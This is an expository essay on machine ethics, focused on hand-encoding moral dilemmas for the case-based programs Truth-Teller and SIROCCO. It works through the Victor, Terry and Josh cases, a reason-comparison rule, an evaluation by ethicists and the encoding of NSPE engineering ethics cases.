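# Encoding moral reasons by hand for machine ethics, and learning them from past cases

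## Moral cases, reasons and precedents as material for a program

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, study how to build a machine that could act ethically on its own. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed the field and found 49 papers describing 48 systems, counting only those that someone had built or had described in enough detail to build. Researchers usually divide these systems into top-down systems, whose builders supply an ethical theory, bottom-up systems, which learn from data, and hybrids of the two.

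Some machine ethics programs compare a moral problem with past or imagined ones and build arguments from the similarities and differences. Someone must first put every case into a form the programs can process.

### What a program needs to know about a case

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, discuss this dilemma. Victor, a young lawyer with his own practice, has a client who needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled. Should he tell the client about his inexperience?

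A human reader fills in a good deal here without noticing: that clients rely on their lawyers, that Victor earns a fee if he keeps quiet, that a botched transaction could cost the client money. A program has none of this. To compare Victor's problem with another one, it needs at least:

- the people involved and the part each plays (Victor, who would disclose; the client, who would hear it; anyone else whom the disclosure affects);
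- the relationships between them, since a lawyer owes a client more than he owes a stranger;
- the actions open to Victor;
- the reasons that support each action;
- some measure of how much is at stake.

A *reason* is a consideration that counts for or against an action in a case, though other considerations can outweigh it. McLaren and Ashley give Victor four reasons to tell: the client's right to know what he or she is buying, the client's right to know of a professional's inexperience, the avoidance of some unknown future harm to the client, and the goodwill that candour may earn Victor later. They also give him two reasons to stay silent, his fee and his professional standing, so a reason can be selfish.

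A well-known philosophical source for the idea that reasons can lose to other reasons is W. D. Ross, who called a duty "prima facie" if it would be one's actual duty provided nothing else of moral importance stood against it. His example was a promise that one ought to break to prevent a serious accident, even though the promise still had some moral weight.

A *principle* is a general statement that backs a reason. The client's right to know of Victor's inexperience, for example, rests on the principle that professionals on whom others depend should disclose such inexperience. McLaren and Ashley give no principle to back the hope of future goodwill. Principles in this sense may have exceptions. "One should normally help those in dire need" is a principle, though nobody could deduce a verdict from it.

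An *alternative action* is something the agent could do other than the two obvious options. McLaren and Ashley coded Victor's case without one, so he can only tell or keep silent. In another of their cases, Rick knows that his father is having an affair, but his mother does not know. Rick could speak to his father before deciding whether to tell her. Similarly, Victor could first ask an experienced colleague to supervise the work. Whoever prepared the case chose to leave that option out, and a program that receives the case cannot detect the omission.

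*Criticality* is a label for how grave the consequences attached to a reason are. The client's right to know of Victor's inexperience is labelled "average" because the story mentions no critical consequences. In another case, Josh recognises a man as a wanted murderer, and the man asks him for the address of the man's surviving ex-wife. The label there is "life-critical", which makes the two dilemmas hard to compare. "Average" is partly a default for stories that leave the stakes open, so it is not purely a measurement of how grave the consequences are.

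A case written this way, as labelled objects and links instead of prose, is a *semantic representation*. In *hand encoding*, a person reads the story and enters that representation. The stored collection of encoded cases is a *case base*.

A *precedent* is a past case and its decision, which people use to guide or constrain the decision of a new case. Victor's dilemma could become a precedent if an ethics board ruled that he must tell. One might read that ruling as a *priority*, a statement that one reason or set of reasons outweighs another. In this case, the client's right to know would outweigh the lawyer's fee. But the ruling alone doesn't show that the board reasoned this way, since it might have ruled the same way because of the possible harm to the client and considered the fee irrelevant.

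### Casuistry and Strong's five steps

Casuistry is the practice of resolving a moral problem by comparing it with paradigm cases, whose answers people take as settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Reasoning* (2003, revised 2018), some medieval Catholic casuists began with a fixed set of questions about an action: where, when, why, how, by what means, to whom and by whom. Complete answers would contain every feature of the action, including the morally relevant ones. The questions are thus a rough scheme for representing cases, but the casuist still has to sort the relevant features from the irrelevant ones.

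The choice of comparison matters as much as the description, because it largely determines the moral conclusion. The same entry gives the example of whether a contract for surrogate motherhood is more like an agreement with a babysitter, which most people accept, or an agreement with a prostitute, about which they are less sure.

Medical ethicists revived casuistry in the 1980s, and one of them, Carson Strong, set out a procedure for it in 1988. McLaren and Ashley summarise it in five steps, which run as follows when one applies them to Victor (the details of the application are only an illustration):

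1. Find the middle-level principles and the duties of particular roles that bear on the situation. "Middle-level" means more specific than a whole ethical theory and more general than a verdict on one case. Here the duties of a lawyer to a client come in.
2. Find the courses of action open to the agent. Victor can tell, keep silent, or perhaps bring in a colleague first.
3. Find the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ from each other, which Strong calls factors. How much could the client lose? Did the client ask about experience? Comparison with other cases of the type helps here.
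4. For each option, find a paradigm case, real or invented, in which that option would be justifiable, and name the principle that would justify it. For telling, one might take a surgeon about to perform a dangerous operation for the first time. For silence, one might take a lawyer who has drawn up dozens of leases and now meets a slightly unusual clause.
5. Compare the case with the paradigms and determine which it is closest to, judging by the factors present.

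Whoever prepares the case must carry out steps 1 to 4. The text of Victor's story does not mention duties, and only someone who knows what lawyers owe their clients will find them there. Listing the options takes some imagination. The factors in step 3 include facts that the story omits, so the preparer has to know what could have been different. In step 4, the preparer must judge both that the paradigm is settled and that a given principle settles it.

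Step 5 seems the best suited to a program, which can line up the factors, count them and report the differences once they are in place. But judging which case is "closest" is difficult, as the philosopher James Rachels's bathtub cases show. In one case, a greedy cousin finds a boy unconscious in a bath and turns on the tap to drown him. In the other, the water is already running and the cousin lets the boy drown. Rachels saw no moral difference between the two, and concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die carries no moral weight in general. Shelly Kagan called this mistake the "additive fallacy". A factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large one in another, because its effect depends on the other features of the case. So a program cannot safely give "the client did not ask" one fixed value and add it up across cases. Someone has to supply beliefs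 about how factors combine, and those beliefs are part of a moral theory.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have little useful advice on how to choose between competing analogies. Renaissance casuists could rely on wide agreement about the paradigm cases, but casuistry becomes more tentative in a society whose members disagree about morality. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who wrote its modern defence, drew nearly the opposite lesson, that people who cannot agree on theories may have to rely more on the cases they do agree about. Choosing which cases to store in a program is therefore a substantive moral choice, since those cases have to serve as the fixed points.

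### Case-based reasoning and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Case-based reasoning is the counterpart of casuistry in artificial intelligence. A case-based program handles a new problem by finding similar stored cases and reusing or adapting what people did in them. Where no single answer is certain, it can use the similarities to construct arguments. McLaren and Ashley place ethics beside law among what they call weak analytic domains, in which people have to justify decisions by argument because they cannot deduce the correct one. In 1995 they knew of no program that combined reasons, principles and cases in one representation. Their own program, Truth-Teller, compares pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth. This is the sort of comparison needed for step 5 of Strong's procedure, but the program does not carry out the whole procedure.

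The effort of preparing material for such programs was already a familiar problem from expert systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define these as programs that apply substantial knowledge of a specific area to solving problems, and warn of unrealistic expectations about them. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a human specialist, wrote down what he or she knew as rules, ran the program on examples and went back to the specialist with the errors.

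*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Its engineers and one expert physiologist worked through 100 selected cases and extracted 55 if-then rules, which no medical textbook of the day contained. The rules exposed gaps and contradictions in the expert's knowledge, which sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated him. On 150 further cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with human ones about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the engineers required.

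Feigenbaum named the general difficulty in the same paper. Looking back on his group's earlier work in chemistry, he wrote that "the acquisition of domain knowledge was the bottleneck problem" in building applied systems. The *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck* is the limit on what a knowledge-based program can do because experts must work to supply its knowledge. He thought it arose because specialists know more than they realise, and another person has to uncover that knowledge through painstaking work on many particular problems. The difficulty is similar in ethics, and perhaps greater. Psychologists have found that people asked to justify a moral intuition are often "dumbfounded" and can offer nothing in its defence.

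The severity of the bottleneck depends on the subject. PUFF took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, a manageable amount that its engineers needed only once. Afterwards the program ran on instrument readings and a few items from the patient's record. A program that compares moral cases has no instrument to supply its input. Case-based reasoning spares its builders much of the labour of distilling rules from cases, but it requires a usable description of every case, including each new one a user brings. Writing each description means reading another story and making all the judgements that Strong's first four steps involve.

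Feigenbaum's group also tried to overcome the bottleneck through learning. Their program META-DENDRAL worked out rules for how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer, using recorded measurements from molecules whose structure chemists already knew. In some tests it reproduced rule sets that the group had earlier obtained from experts, and for one family of compounds it found rules that chemists had not yet worked out. This gives some encouragement to anyone hoping to learn moral reasons from past decisions, but META-DENDRAL's training data was already expressed in the terms its rules used, namely atoms, bonds and measurements. Records of moral decisions usually contain a story and a verdict in ordinary prose, so a person or program must still identify the reasons that connect the two.

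### Why artificial intelligence and law matters here

Researchers who build programs for legal reasoning met the same encoding problem and have a better-developed vocabulary for it. Their basic unit is the *factor*, a recurring fact pattern that favours one side of a dispute. When a company sues over a stolen trade secret, it helps the company that it guarded the secret carefully, and it helps the defendant that the company had told outsiders about it. A factor is the legal counterpart of a coded reason. Its *magnitude*, or how strongly it is present (two outsiders or two thousand), is the nearest counterpart of criticality, though it measures a fact and not directly how grave a consequence is. Kevin Ashley came to ethics from this research, and he and McLaren considered borrowing factors for their moral cases. Law also has far more written decisions than ethics, and many include the court's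 own statement of its reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that a lawyer can always try to distinguish one case from another, yet the law requires like cases to be decided alike, so a past decision constrains later ones in a way that a private moral verdict does not. This pressure for consistency is the starting point for formal theories of precedent, such as John Horty's, in which earlier decisions shift the weights of the reasons in a new case. The method has had the most material to work with in law, though its results there may not fully carry over to ethics.

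There are five competing views on what should replace or support encoding by hand. The first is that experts should keep encoding the cases. The second is that people should name the duties and a program should learn their weights. The third is that each decision should determine which reasons outweigh others, and the fourth is that the reasons should be extracted from the text of past decisions. The fifth is that a program needs no coded reasons. The disagreement depends on whether past decisions reveal the reasons behind them, and on how reliably people and programs assign reasons, alternatives and criticality to a case.

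## How Truth-Teller's cases were encoded by hand

Truth-Teller prints two dilemmas in plain English, followed by a few paragraphs that compare them, but it cannot read a story. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that people enter a separate description of each dilemma in symbols, and the program works from that. Whatever the program prints about the ethics of a case comes from that description or from the classification schemes and rules that McLaren and Ashley built in beforehand.

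### What the encoder enters

The encoder, the person who turns a story into such a description, has to name the actors. These are a truth teller, who faces the decision; a truth receiver, who would hear the truth; and anyone else the decision affects. The encoder also enters their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons. The actions always include telling the truth and some way of not telling it, either silence or an outright lie. The encoder attaches each reason to the action it supports and to the people who would benefit.

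The story itself supplies little of a case's encoded description. In McLaren and Ashley's example, Terry coaches a Little League team and discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over age. He has to decide whether to ignore this. In the description, Terry is the truth teller, the league authority is the truth receiver, and the affected others are Sammie, Sammie's teammates and the players on other teams. No league official or opposing players appear in the story, so the encoder had to think of them. The encoder also had to turn "ignore this information" into the action of keeping silent.

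The encoder also supplies the reasons. Terry has two reasons to tell the truth: to set the children an example of honesty, and to be fair to the other teams under the rules of the game. He has two reasons to stay silent: his team's competitive advantage, and the distress the truth would cause Sammie. The encoding gives him no alternative action, though a real coach might well talk to Sammie's parents before going to the league.

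The program places these entries in two hierarchies, which McLaren and Ashley built in LOOM, a language for representing knowledge. One is a taxonomy of about 80 relationships, including family, commercial and acquaintance relations. It also has more abstract types, such as high-trust, minimal-trust and authority relations. Once the encoder enters that Victor is the client's attorney, the program can treat their relationship as one with a high level of trust and duty.

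The other hierarchy contains reasons. McLaren and Ashley based it on *Lying*, a book by the philosopher Sissela Bok, and put four general reasons at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Every other reason descends from one of these. For example, the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience and Terry's reason to uphold the rules of the game both come under fairness. Victor's fee and the competitive advantage of Terry's team come under producing benefit.

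Each reason also has three facets: its criticality, whether it is altruistic (it benefits someone other than the truth teller), and whether it is principled (an ethical principle backs it).

Truth-Teller's hierarchies had to be built by hand only once, but each new case has to be described by hand. A questionable choice in a hierarchy affects every comparison that involves the reason or relationship concerned, while one in a case description affects only the comparisons that include that case.

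### Victor and Terry in four phases

McLaren and Ashley trace one comparison through the whole program. The trace shows fairly precisely which parts of the output the program computes and which a person had already decided.

In the *alignment* phase, the program matches the reasons, relationships and actions in one case with similar ones in the other. It matches the two actions of telling the truth because they are the same. It then matches Victor's two reasons about disclosure (the client's right to know what he or she is buying, and the right to know of Victor's inexperience) with Terry's reason to uphold the rules. All three reasons come under fairness, so the program counts them as an "abstract" match even though they differ. Terry's wish to set an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a distinction.

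The matching is automatic, but it depends on which reasons the encoder listed and where they were placed in the hierarchy. If McLaren and Ashley had put the right to disclosure under veracity, which would have been defensible, the match with the rules of a game would disappear. The matching also depends on the action that each reason supports. Victor wants to spare his client some unknown future harm and Terry wants to spare Sammie distress, and both look like ways of avoiding harm. The output does not present them as common ground, presumably because Victor's reason supports speaking and Terry's supports keeping quiet.

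*Qualification* comes next. The program attaches tags that strengthen or weaken each reason within its own case. It tags the client's right to know of Victor's inexperience in four ways:

- high trust and high duty, because the relationship is between a professional adviser and a client;
- principled, because the encoder linked the reason to a principle about disclosing professional inexperience;
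- average criticality, because the story leaves the stakes open;
- altruistic, because the client benefits and Victor does not.

Terry's reason to uphold the rules gets the same tags, except that trust and duty are only average. A coach does not normally owe a great deal to the players on other teams.

The tags for trust, duty and altruism follow from the entries for the relationship and the beneficiary. The criticality tag came from elsewhere, because the program cannot read the story and so cannot notice when information is missing from it. Either a person entered "average", or it was the default.

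In a second step of the same phase, the program tags the alignments between the two cases. It records that only Terry has the reason about children, that Victor's fairness reason is stronger than Terry's, and that telling the truth is "fully principled" only in Terry's case. The last tag means that both of Terry's reasons to tell have principles attached, whereas Victor's hope of goodwill has none. Qualification can also consider untried alternatives, but neither description included any.

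*Marshaling* means choosing which similarities and differences to put into the argument. The program first assigns the pair of cases to one of five "comparison contexts":

1. The dilemmas are comparable because the cases share similar reasons both for telling and for not telling.
2. The dilemmas are comparable because both have critical consequences.
3. The cases share similar reasons for one of the two actions only.
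4. The dilemmas are incomparable because no reasons for the same action are similar.
5. The dilemmas are incomparable because the consequences differ in criticality.

Victor and Terry fall into the first context. They share fairness as a reason to tell the truth and benefit as a reason to keep silent, so the program presents these similarities first. It then collects any support for arguing that one of them has the better case for telling the truth. It finds one point in Victor's favour and four in Terry's, each of which depends on something a person entered or judged.

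| Point in the output | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Victor's fairness reason is stronger, because of trust and duty | The attorney–client relationship, and its place in the taxonomy |
| Terry can set an example of honesty for children | The presence of this reason in Terry's list and its absence from Victor's |
| The benefit of silence is weaker in Terry's case, because the competitive advantage is "probably small" | A judgement about the size of the advantage, which McLaren and Ashley do not trace to a particular entry |
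| Terry's reasons for telling are all principled | The links from his reasons to principles, and the missing link for Victor's hope of goodwill |
| Terry's reasons for telling are all altruistic | The beneficiaries of his reasons, and the entry of Victor as the beneficiary of goodwill |

Future goodwill is one of Victor's reasons *to tell* the truth, yet in this comparison it only weakens his case for telling, once in each of the last two rows. If the encoder had left it out, all of Victor's remaining reasons to tell would be principled and altruistic, and Terry would lose two of his four points. One could defend this result by arguing that a selfish motive taints an honest act, but that moral view is contestable, and whether it affects the output depends on whether the encoder happened to think of goodwill.

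The *interpretation* phase turns the selected points into prose. The program follows a network of sentence patterns, with a separate part for each comparison context, and each pattern produces roughly one sentence. This phase involves no new moral judgement, but the fluent text can make the program look more perceptive than it is. For example, a phrase about disclosing professional inexperience is little more than the name of a reason that someone typed in.

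The program does not give a verdict on either dilemma. For Victor and Terry, it prints an argument for each side without weighing the one point against the four. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* says more generally that the program avoids moral judgements.

### The rule for comparing two reasons

The claim that Victor's fairness reason is "stronger" rests on a rule that McLaren and Ashley print in a footnote. Let X and Y be two reasons. The rule has three conditions:

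- C: X has higher criticality than Y.
- S: X has at least one qualifier that is stronger than Y's. The qualifiers listed are trust, duty, altruism and being principled.
- N: X has no qualifier that is weaker than Y's.

X is stronger than Y if and only if C *or* S *and* N. The footnote has no brackets, so one can read it in two ways:

$$C \lor (S \land N) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (C \lor S) \land N$$

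Higher criticality is enough on the left-hand reading, but the right-hand reading also requires X to be no weaker than Y in any qualifier.

This makes no difference for Victor and Terry. Their fairness reasons have the same criticality, so C is false and both formulas reduce to "S and N". Victor's reason is higher in trust and duty and equal in the rest, so it is stronger under both formulas.

The readings give different results when X has higher criticality and Y has higher trust. Suppose X is a reason to warn a stranger of a danger to life, and Y is a reason to give a client some ordinary information. The two are equal in duty, altruism and principle. For X, condition C is true, S is false and N is false, because X is weaker in trust. So X is stronger than Y on the left-hand reading but not on the right-hand one.

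One also has to test whether the rule makes Y stronger than X. For Y, C is false, but S is true because of trust, and N is true because Y is not weaker in any of the four listed qualifiers. So Y is stronger than X on both readings. On the left-hand reading, each reason is stronger than the other, which makes no sense. On the right-hand reading, the ordinary duty to the client outweighs the danger to life.

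The trouble comes from leaving criticality off the list of qualifiers. Elsewhere McLaren and Ashley do describe high criticality as a qualifier. If one adds it to the list, N becomes false for Y, and the results change again:

| | Qualifiers as the footnote lists them | Criticality also counts as a qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| C or (S and N) | Each is stronger than the other | X, the more critical reason, is stronger |
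| (C or S) and N | Y, the reason with more trust, is stronger | Neither is stronger |

They probably intended the reading in the top right-hand cell. It is a sensible rule, in which higher criticality takes precedence and the other qualifiers matter only between reasons of equal criticality. It also follows the usual convention in logic and programming of applying "and" before "or". The program must have used some definite version, and the slip may exist only in the footnote. But anyone rebuilding Truth-Teller from the paper would have to choose a version, and the choice determines whether grave consequences can be outweighed by a close professional relationship.

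In every version, the rule does no arithmetic, because the levels are words such as "average" and "high". If two equally critical reasons are each better in a different qualifier, neither is stronger. This caution has some merit, since nobody knows how many units of trust equal one unit of principle. However, it also allows a single entry to remove a conclusion. If the encoder had linked no principle to either of Victor's disclosure reasons, they would be higher than Terry's in trust and duty but lower in principle. Neither side would be stronger, and the only point in Victor's favour would disappear from the output.

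### Victor and Josh

The comparison between Victor and Josh shows that the criticality label has much more influence than the other facets. In Josh's case, a wanted murderer asks him for the address of the murderer's surviving ex-wife. The program starts this comparison with the differences rather than the similarities. It prints that the possible consequences are "qualitatively different", that those of Josh's decision are life-critical, and that the dilemmas are therefore hard to compare. It then gives Josh's two reasons for not telling the truth, which are the danger to the life of his neighbour Judy and her family's distress if the murder occurs. Finally, it goes through all six of Victor's reasons and describes them as far less critical than Josh's.

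It stops there, with no argument about whether Victor or Josh has the better case for telling the truth, because the pair falls into the fifth context, incomparable dilemmas with different criticality. That context is defined only by the difference in criticality. Unlike a difference in trust, altruism or principle, which affects the argument about two cases, a difference in criticality can prevent the argument.

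This result seems right for Josh, since a lawyer's embarrassment about his inexperience has very little bearing on whether to help a murderer. But the program reached it because someone had labelled one set of consequences "life-critical" and the other "average".

The following illustration changes one label in Victor's case. It applies the printed definitions by hand; McLaren and Ashley did not run it. The story contains almost nothing about the transaction, but suppose the client needs it to pay for an urgent operation and the encoder knows this. The encoder therefore labels Victor's reason to avoid an unknown future harm "life-critical" instead of "average", and changes nothing else.

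Alignment with Terry's case stays the same because it depends on the hierarchy of reasons, not on criticality, and the relabelled reason already had no match in Terry's case. The tags on the fairness reasons also stay the same, and Victor's is still the stronger. The change affects marshaling, where the consequences are now life-critical in one case and average in the other, which fits the definition of the fifth context. The output would open with this difference in consequences and list Terry's reasons as far less critical. It would no longer include any of the five points in the table above, four of which favour Terry.

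The comparison with Josh, whose answer could get his neighbour killed, would change in the opposite direction. Both cases would have critical consequences, so they would fit the second context and the program would present them as comparable. Changing one label would therefore bring Victor's dilemma closer to Josh's and further from that of the coach with an over-age player.

This is uncertain because Victor and Terry would still share reasons on both sides, and so still fit the first context, and the printed definitions do not specify which context takes precedence. The original comparison of Victor and Josh suggests that the context about criticality does. Their printed reasons for silence have little in common, so the fourth context may also have fitted them, but the program used the one about criticality. If the first context did take precedence, the relabelling would affect the comparison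 with Terry much less.

Both labels are reasonable. Someone who knows about the operation has good grounds for "life-critical", but the three sentences about Victor alone provide none. The problem is that the program treats "average" the same way whether it means "the story gives no indication" or "we checked, and nothing terrible can happen".

### What five ethicists thought of the output

McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade the program's texts. They called the evaluation "formative", meaning its main purpose was to find out what to improve. The five people they thank for taking part include Carson Strong, whose procedure for casuistry had partly inspired the work.

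In the first experiment, the ethicists received 22 comparison texts. The program had written 20 of them, about randomly selected pairs of cases. A graduate student in medical ethics had written one of the remaining two, and a law professor had written the other. The ethicists knew that some texts came from people and some from a computer program, but not which or how many. McLaren and Ashley asked them to grade each text as they would an undergraduate's short answer, and to ignore clumsy wording unless it seriously affected the substance. The ethicists gave each text three grades from 1 to 10.

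| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 program texts, mean | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 human texts, mean | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 program texts about Victor, graded as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human texts scored 1.5 to 1.9 points higher. One of them had the highest mean of all 22 texts on every measure, with 9 for reasonableness and 8.8 for the other two. This implies that the other human text scored only about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's texts beat it on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging, but the result is modest because the human benchmark consists of two texts of rather different quality. They acknowledge that their sample of human comparisons was too small. The people and the program also did not write about the same pairs of cases, which may explain some of the difference in scores. McLaren and Ashley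 thought a stricter design would be premature.

The second experiment, in the last row of the table, tested sensitivity to context. The ethicists read five texts comparing Victor's case with five different cases, including Terry's and Josh's, and gave the whole set one grade in each column. Context sensitivity rose from the lowest of the three means to the highest. McLaren and Ashley think this was at least partly because the program's sensitivity is easier to see when the same case appears next to several others. That is plausible, given how differently the program treats Terry and Josh. But each mean in this row comes from only five grades, and all the texts are about Victor's case, so a rise of 0.9 is weak evidence that the program handles context well in general.

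The ethicists' written comments are perhaps more informative than their grades. Several complained that the program never tests hypothetical variations of a case. It takes its description of the case as fixed, whereas an ethicist would want to know whether the answer would change if the client had asked about Victor's experience, or if an experienced colleague could check the work. McLaren and Ashley accepted that testing such variations would need a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and actors, and they considered borrowing factors from legal reasoning partly for this purpose.

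The ethicists also tended to question the abstract matches. One objected to the program's use of "producing benefit" to connect professional status with financial gain. McLaren and Ashley offer two explanations. The ethicist may have disagreed with the hierarchy and wanted a more specific category between these reasons and "producing benefit", such as selfish benefits from a job. Or people thinking about dilemmas may normally look for exact matches between reasons and often have little interest in abstract ones. Both complaints are about what people had put into the program, and the second is also about how the program used it.

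### Why the grades do not test the encoding

The ethicists graded finished texts, and McLaren and Ashley do not report asking them to check the descriptions behind those texts. We therefore cannot tell from the grades whether a good text came from a clever comparison or from a thoughtful encoder. The problem is clearest with completeness. If the ethicists found a text shallow, the program might have left out an important reason during marshaling, or the encoder might never have entered it. A high grade is also ambiguous, because much of each text recites the reasons in the description. In the comparison with Josh, for example, the program does hardly anything with Victor's six reasons except list them.

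Each case also had only one description. One could test the encoding by having several people describe the same stories independently and running the program on each version. If Victor's case came out comparable to Terry's in one version and incomparable in another, the program's output would depend on who had prepared the case. McLaren and Ashley did not run this test, so their results don't show how far encoders would agree. Another useful test would change one label at a time in a single description, as in the illustration about the operation, to find which labels affect the output most.

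How the program was developed makes the grades still harder to interpret. McLaren and Ashley built their representation through repeated rounds of design and evaluation. This is a reasonable way to build a program, but the representation may suit the kind of story it was refined on better than new ones. The evaluation supports their conclusion that the comparisons are mostly reasonable, though not as good as human ones, given descriptions like theirs. It doesn't show how well the program would do with descriptions by someone who had not designed the hierarchies.

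McLaren (2006), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, ranked ethical reasoning among the hardest tasks in artificial intelligence. In a 2011 chapter of the same title, he added that philosophers do not agree on the best ethical theory, and that all the theories are difficult to put into a computer "without relying on simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation". He also described the beliefs and principles that people use in ethical decisions as varied and not fully understood. He did not single out Truth-Teller's labels, but his remarks fit them well, since a default of "average" criticality is a simplifying assumption and placing a client's right to know under fairness is an interpretation.

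By then, McLaren and Ashley (1999) had already designed a deliberately limited language for describing cases in SIROCCO, a program about engineering ethics that followed Truth-Teller. They also designed a web tool for entering the cases, partly to make the descriptions more consistent. A tool like this can restrict the terms an encoder uses, but the encoder still has to decide which terms fit the story.

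## The view that experts should encode the cases

Most of the ethical content in Truth-Teller's output came from the people who had described the cases. Supporters of expert encoding can argue that any method depends on human judgement in this way, because whether a lawyer's fee counts as a reason to stay silent is a moral question that somebody has to answer. A program that learns from past verdicts gets its answer from the people who gave those verdicts, or from whoever chose which features of each case to record. They can therefore conclude that the judgement should come from someone who knows the field and writes it down where others can read it.

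Encoding a case by hand also makes someone answerable for the judgment. A client who thinks the stakes in Victor's case are well above "average" can ask the encoder why she chose that label, and the encoder can defend or change it. Nobody can give a comparable answer about one number among the millions in a trained neural network. But this advantage depends on recording who chose each label, because otherwise the client won't know whom to ask.

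An explicit description is also easier to correct. If the encoder forgot that Victor could ask a colleague to supervise him, a reader who notices can add the option and run the program again. Software can find some of the errors too. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements for Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a method for doing this with rules for robots. Lawyers and ethicists helped to identify the rules for a firefighting drone and a care robot. The method checks whether any rules conflict or are redundant, then whether a model of the robot's behaviour complies with them. It can't detect a rule that the experts forgot, or a mistake that they all made.

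Finally, a small case base may be enough for some purposes. A student of professional ethics probably learns more from thirty cases with explained reasons than from thirty thousand verdicts without them, and an adviser looking for a precedent needs only one good match. The argument is much weaker for a robot that has to act by itself in situations nobody foresaw, so expert encoding is easier to defend for teaching and advice.

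The weak point of this view is deciding who counts as an expert. *Taking Principles Seriously* contrasts programs that learn from lay people's perceptions of fairness with programs that follow formalised principles, such as Kant's categorical imperative. Lay people may be prejudiced, but philosophers disagree about the principles and have no authority to settle the matter for everyone else. A profession with its own code of ethics and a board that interprets it partly avoids this difficulty, because the board has a recognised role even though it may be wrong. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley turned to such a board for SIROCCO, the most developed product of the expert-encoding approach.

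### The engineers' ethics board

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States set up its Board of Ethical Review in June 1954. According to NSPE's *New Ethics Case Studies Published* (2021), engineers and local branches had often asked how the society's code of ethics applied to specific circumstances. The board published its first case in 1958, about questionable actions on a World Bank-financed hydroelectric project. By the autumn of 2021 the catalogue contained nearly 650 cases, or about ten a year.

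A published case contains a short narrative, usually with figures called Engineer A or Client B, followed by ethical questions and the board's analysis and conclusions. The board cites provisions of the code and often earlier cases. NSPE also maintains a database that connects the cases to the relevant sections of the code. Truth-Teller's encoders had to decide which principles applied to a story, whereas in these cases the board has already published its answer.

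These answers can go out of date. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 are included "solely for historic purposes" and may no longer be valid, because the code, the law and other regulations have changed since. Someone therefore has to maintain any case base built from the opinions, checking whether each cited provision is still in force and has the same wording.

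### How facts can define a principle

Provision II.1.a of the NSPE code requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, when their judgement is overruled in circumstances that "endanger life or property". It does not specify how likely the danger has to be or which authorities are appropriate. Programmers could easily store the provision in a computer, but they could not get the computer to deduce from it what an engineer should do in a particular case.

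In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) explains this difficulty using two kinds of definition. An *intensional* definition gives the conditions something must meet. For example, "a triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides" is enough to classify any figure. An *extensional* definition lists instances, such as Denmark, Norway and Sweden for "Scandinavian country". McLaren thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to give ethical principles intensional definitions that people could apply by deduction. But when experts explain their decisions, they often link a principle to particular facts of the case. Over many decisions, these links form an extensional definition of the principle.

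McLaren says that experts *operationalize* a principle when they link it to facts in this way, and he calls their methods operationalization techniques. The most direct is to cite a provision and the events that made it relevant. The board can also cite an earlier case, which implies that its facts resemble the new ones in some respect that matters. The case base stores these associations, so II.1.a is linked to a growing collection of situations to which the board has applied it.

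SIROCCO stands for "System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes". Its cases are in the Ethics Transcription Language, a restricted language for describing events and their order in time. In outline, the program handles a new problem as follows:

1. A person reads the story and transcribes its events into the language, with their order.
2. The program searches the case base for cases with similar facts. An initial phase of retrieval produces the candidates.
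3. The program uses the order of events to help determine whether a candidate resembles the new problem at a deeper level, and whether and how someone violated a provision.
4. It uses the links in the similar cases to predict which provisions and earlier cases are relevant to the new problem, and suggests them to the user.

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* notes that SIROCCO avoids moral judgements and offers information that may help the user to make one. This fits the argument for expert encoding quite well, because a person remains responsible for both describing the case and deciding it.

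### A flood study that the client declined

A case from NSPE shows what the transcription involves. Engineer A is working for Client B on a tidal crossing that will let more water through. He proposes that a specialist carry out a complex and costly analysis of whether the crossing, together with rising sea levels, will cause flood damage to twenty homes upstream. He expects the question to be difficult at the project's public hearings. Client B tells him to go ahead without the analysis unless the regulators ask for it. The board considered whether Engineer A has an obligation to address conditions that have not yet occurred, and what he could reasonably do.

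The following illustrative transcription is in ordinary English rather than the syntax of the Ethics Transcription Language, and nobody ran it through SIROCCO.

| Event | Position in time | What the encoder has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A proposes the flood analysis | During his work for Client B | Is this a professional judgement about safety, or preparation for a hearing? |
| Client B tells him to proceed without it unless regulators ask | After the proposal | Is this a refusal or a postponement? |
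| Floods damage the twenty homes | In the future, if at all | Does an event that may never happen belong in the record? |

One encoder might treat the proposal as a judgement about safety, the client's answer as a refusal, and the flooding as a danger to property. Provision II.1.a would then seem to apply, since someone has overruled an engineer's judgement in dangerous circumstances. Another encoder might write that Engineer A was preparing for a hearing, that the client postponed an optional study, and that nothing has flooded. The case then looks like an ordinary disagreement about a budget, and the most relevant provision may be the one that requires engineers to act as faithful agents for their clients. Both encoders could defend their versions from the text.

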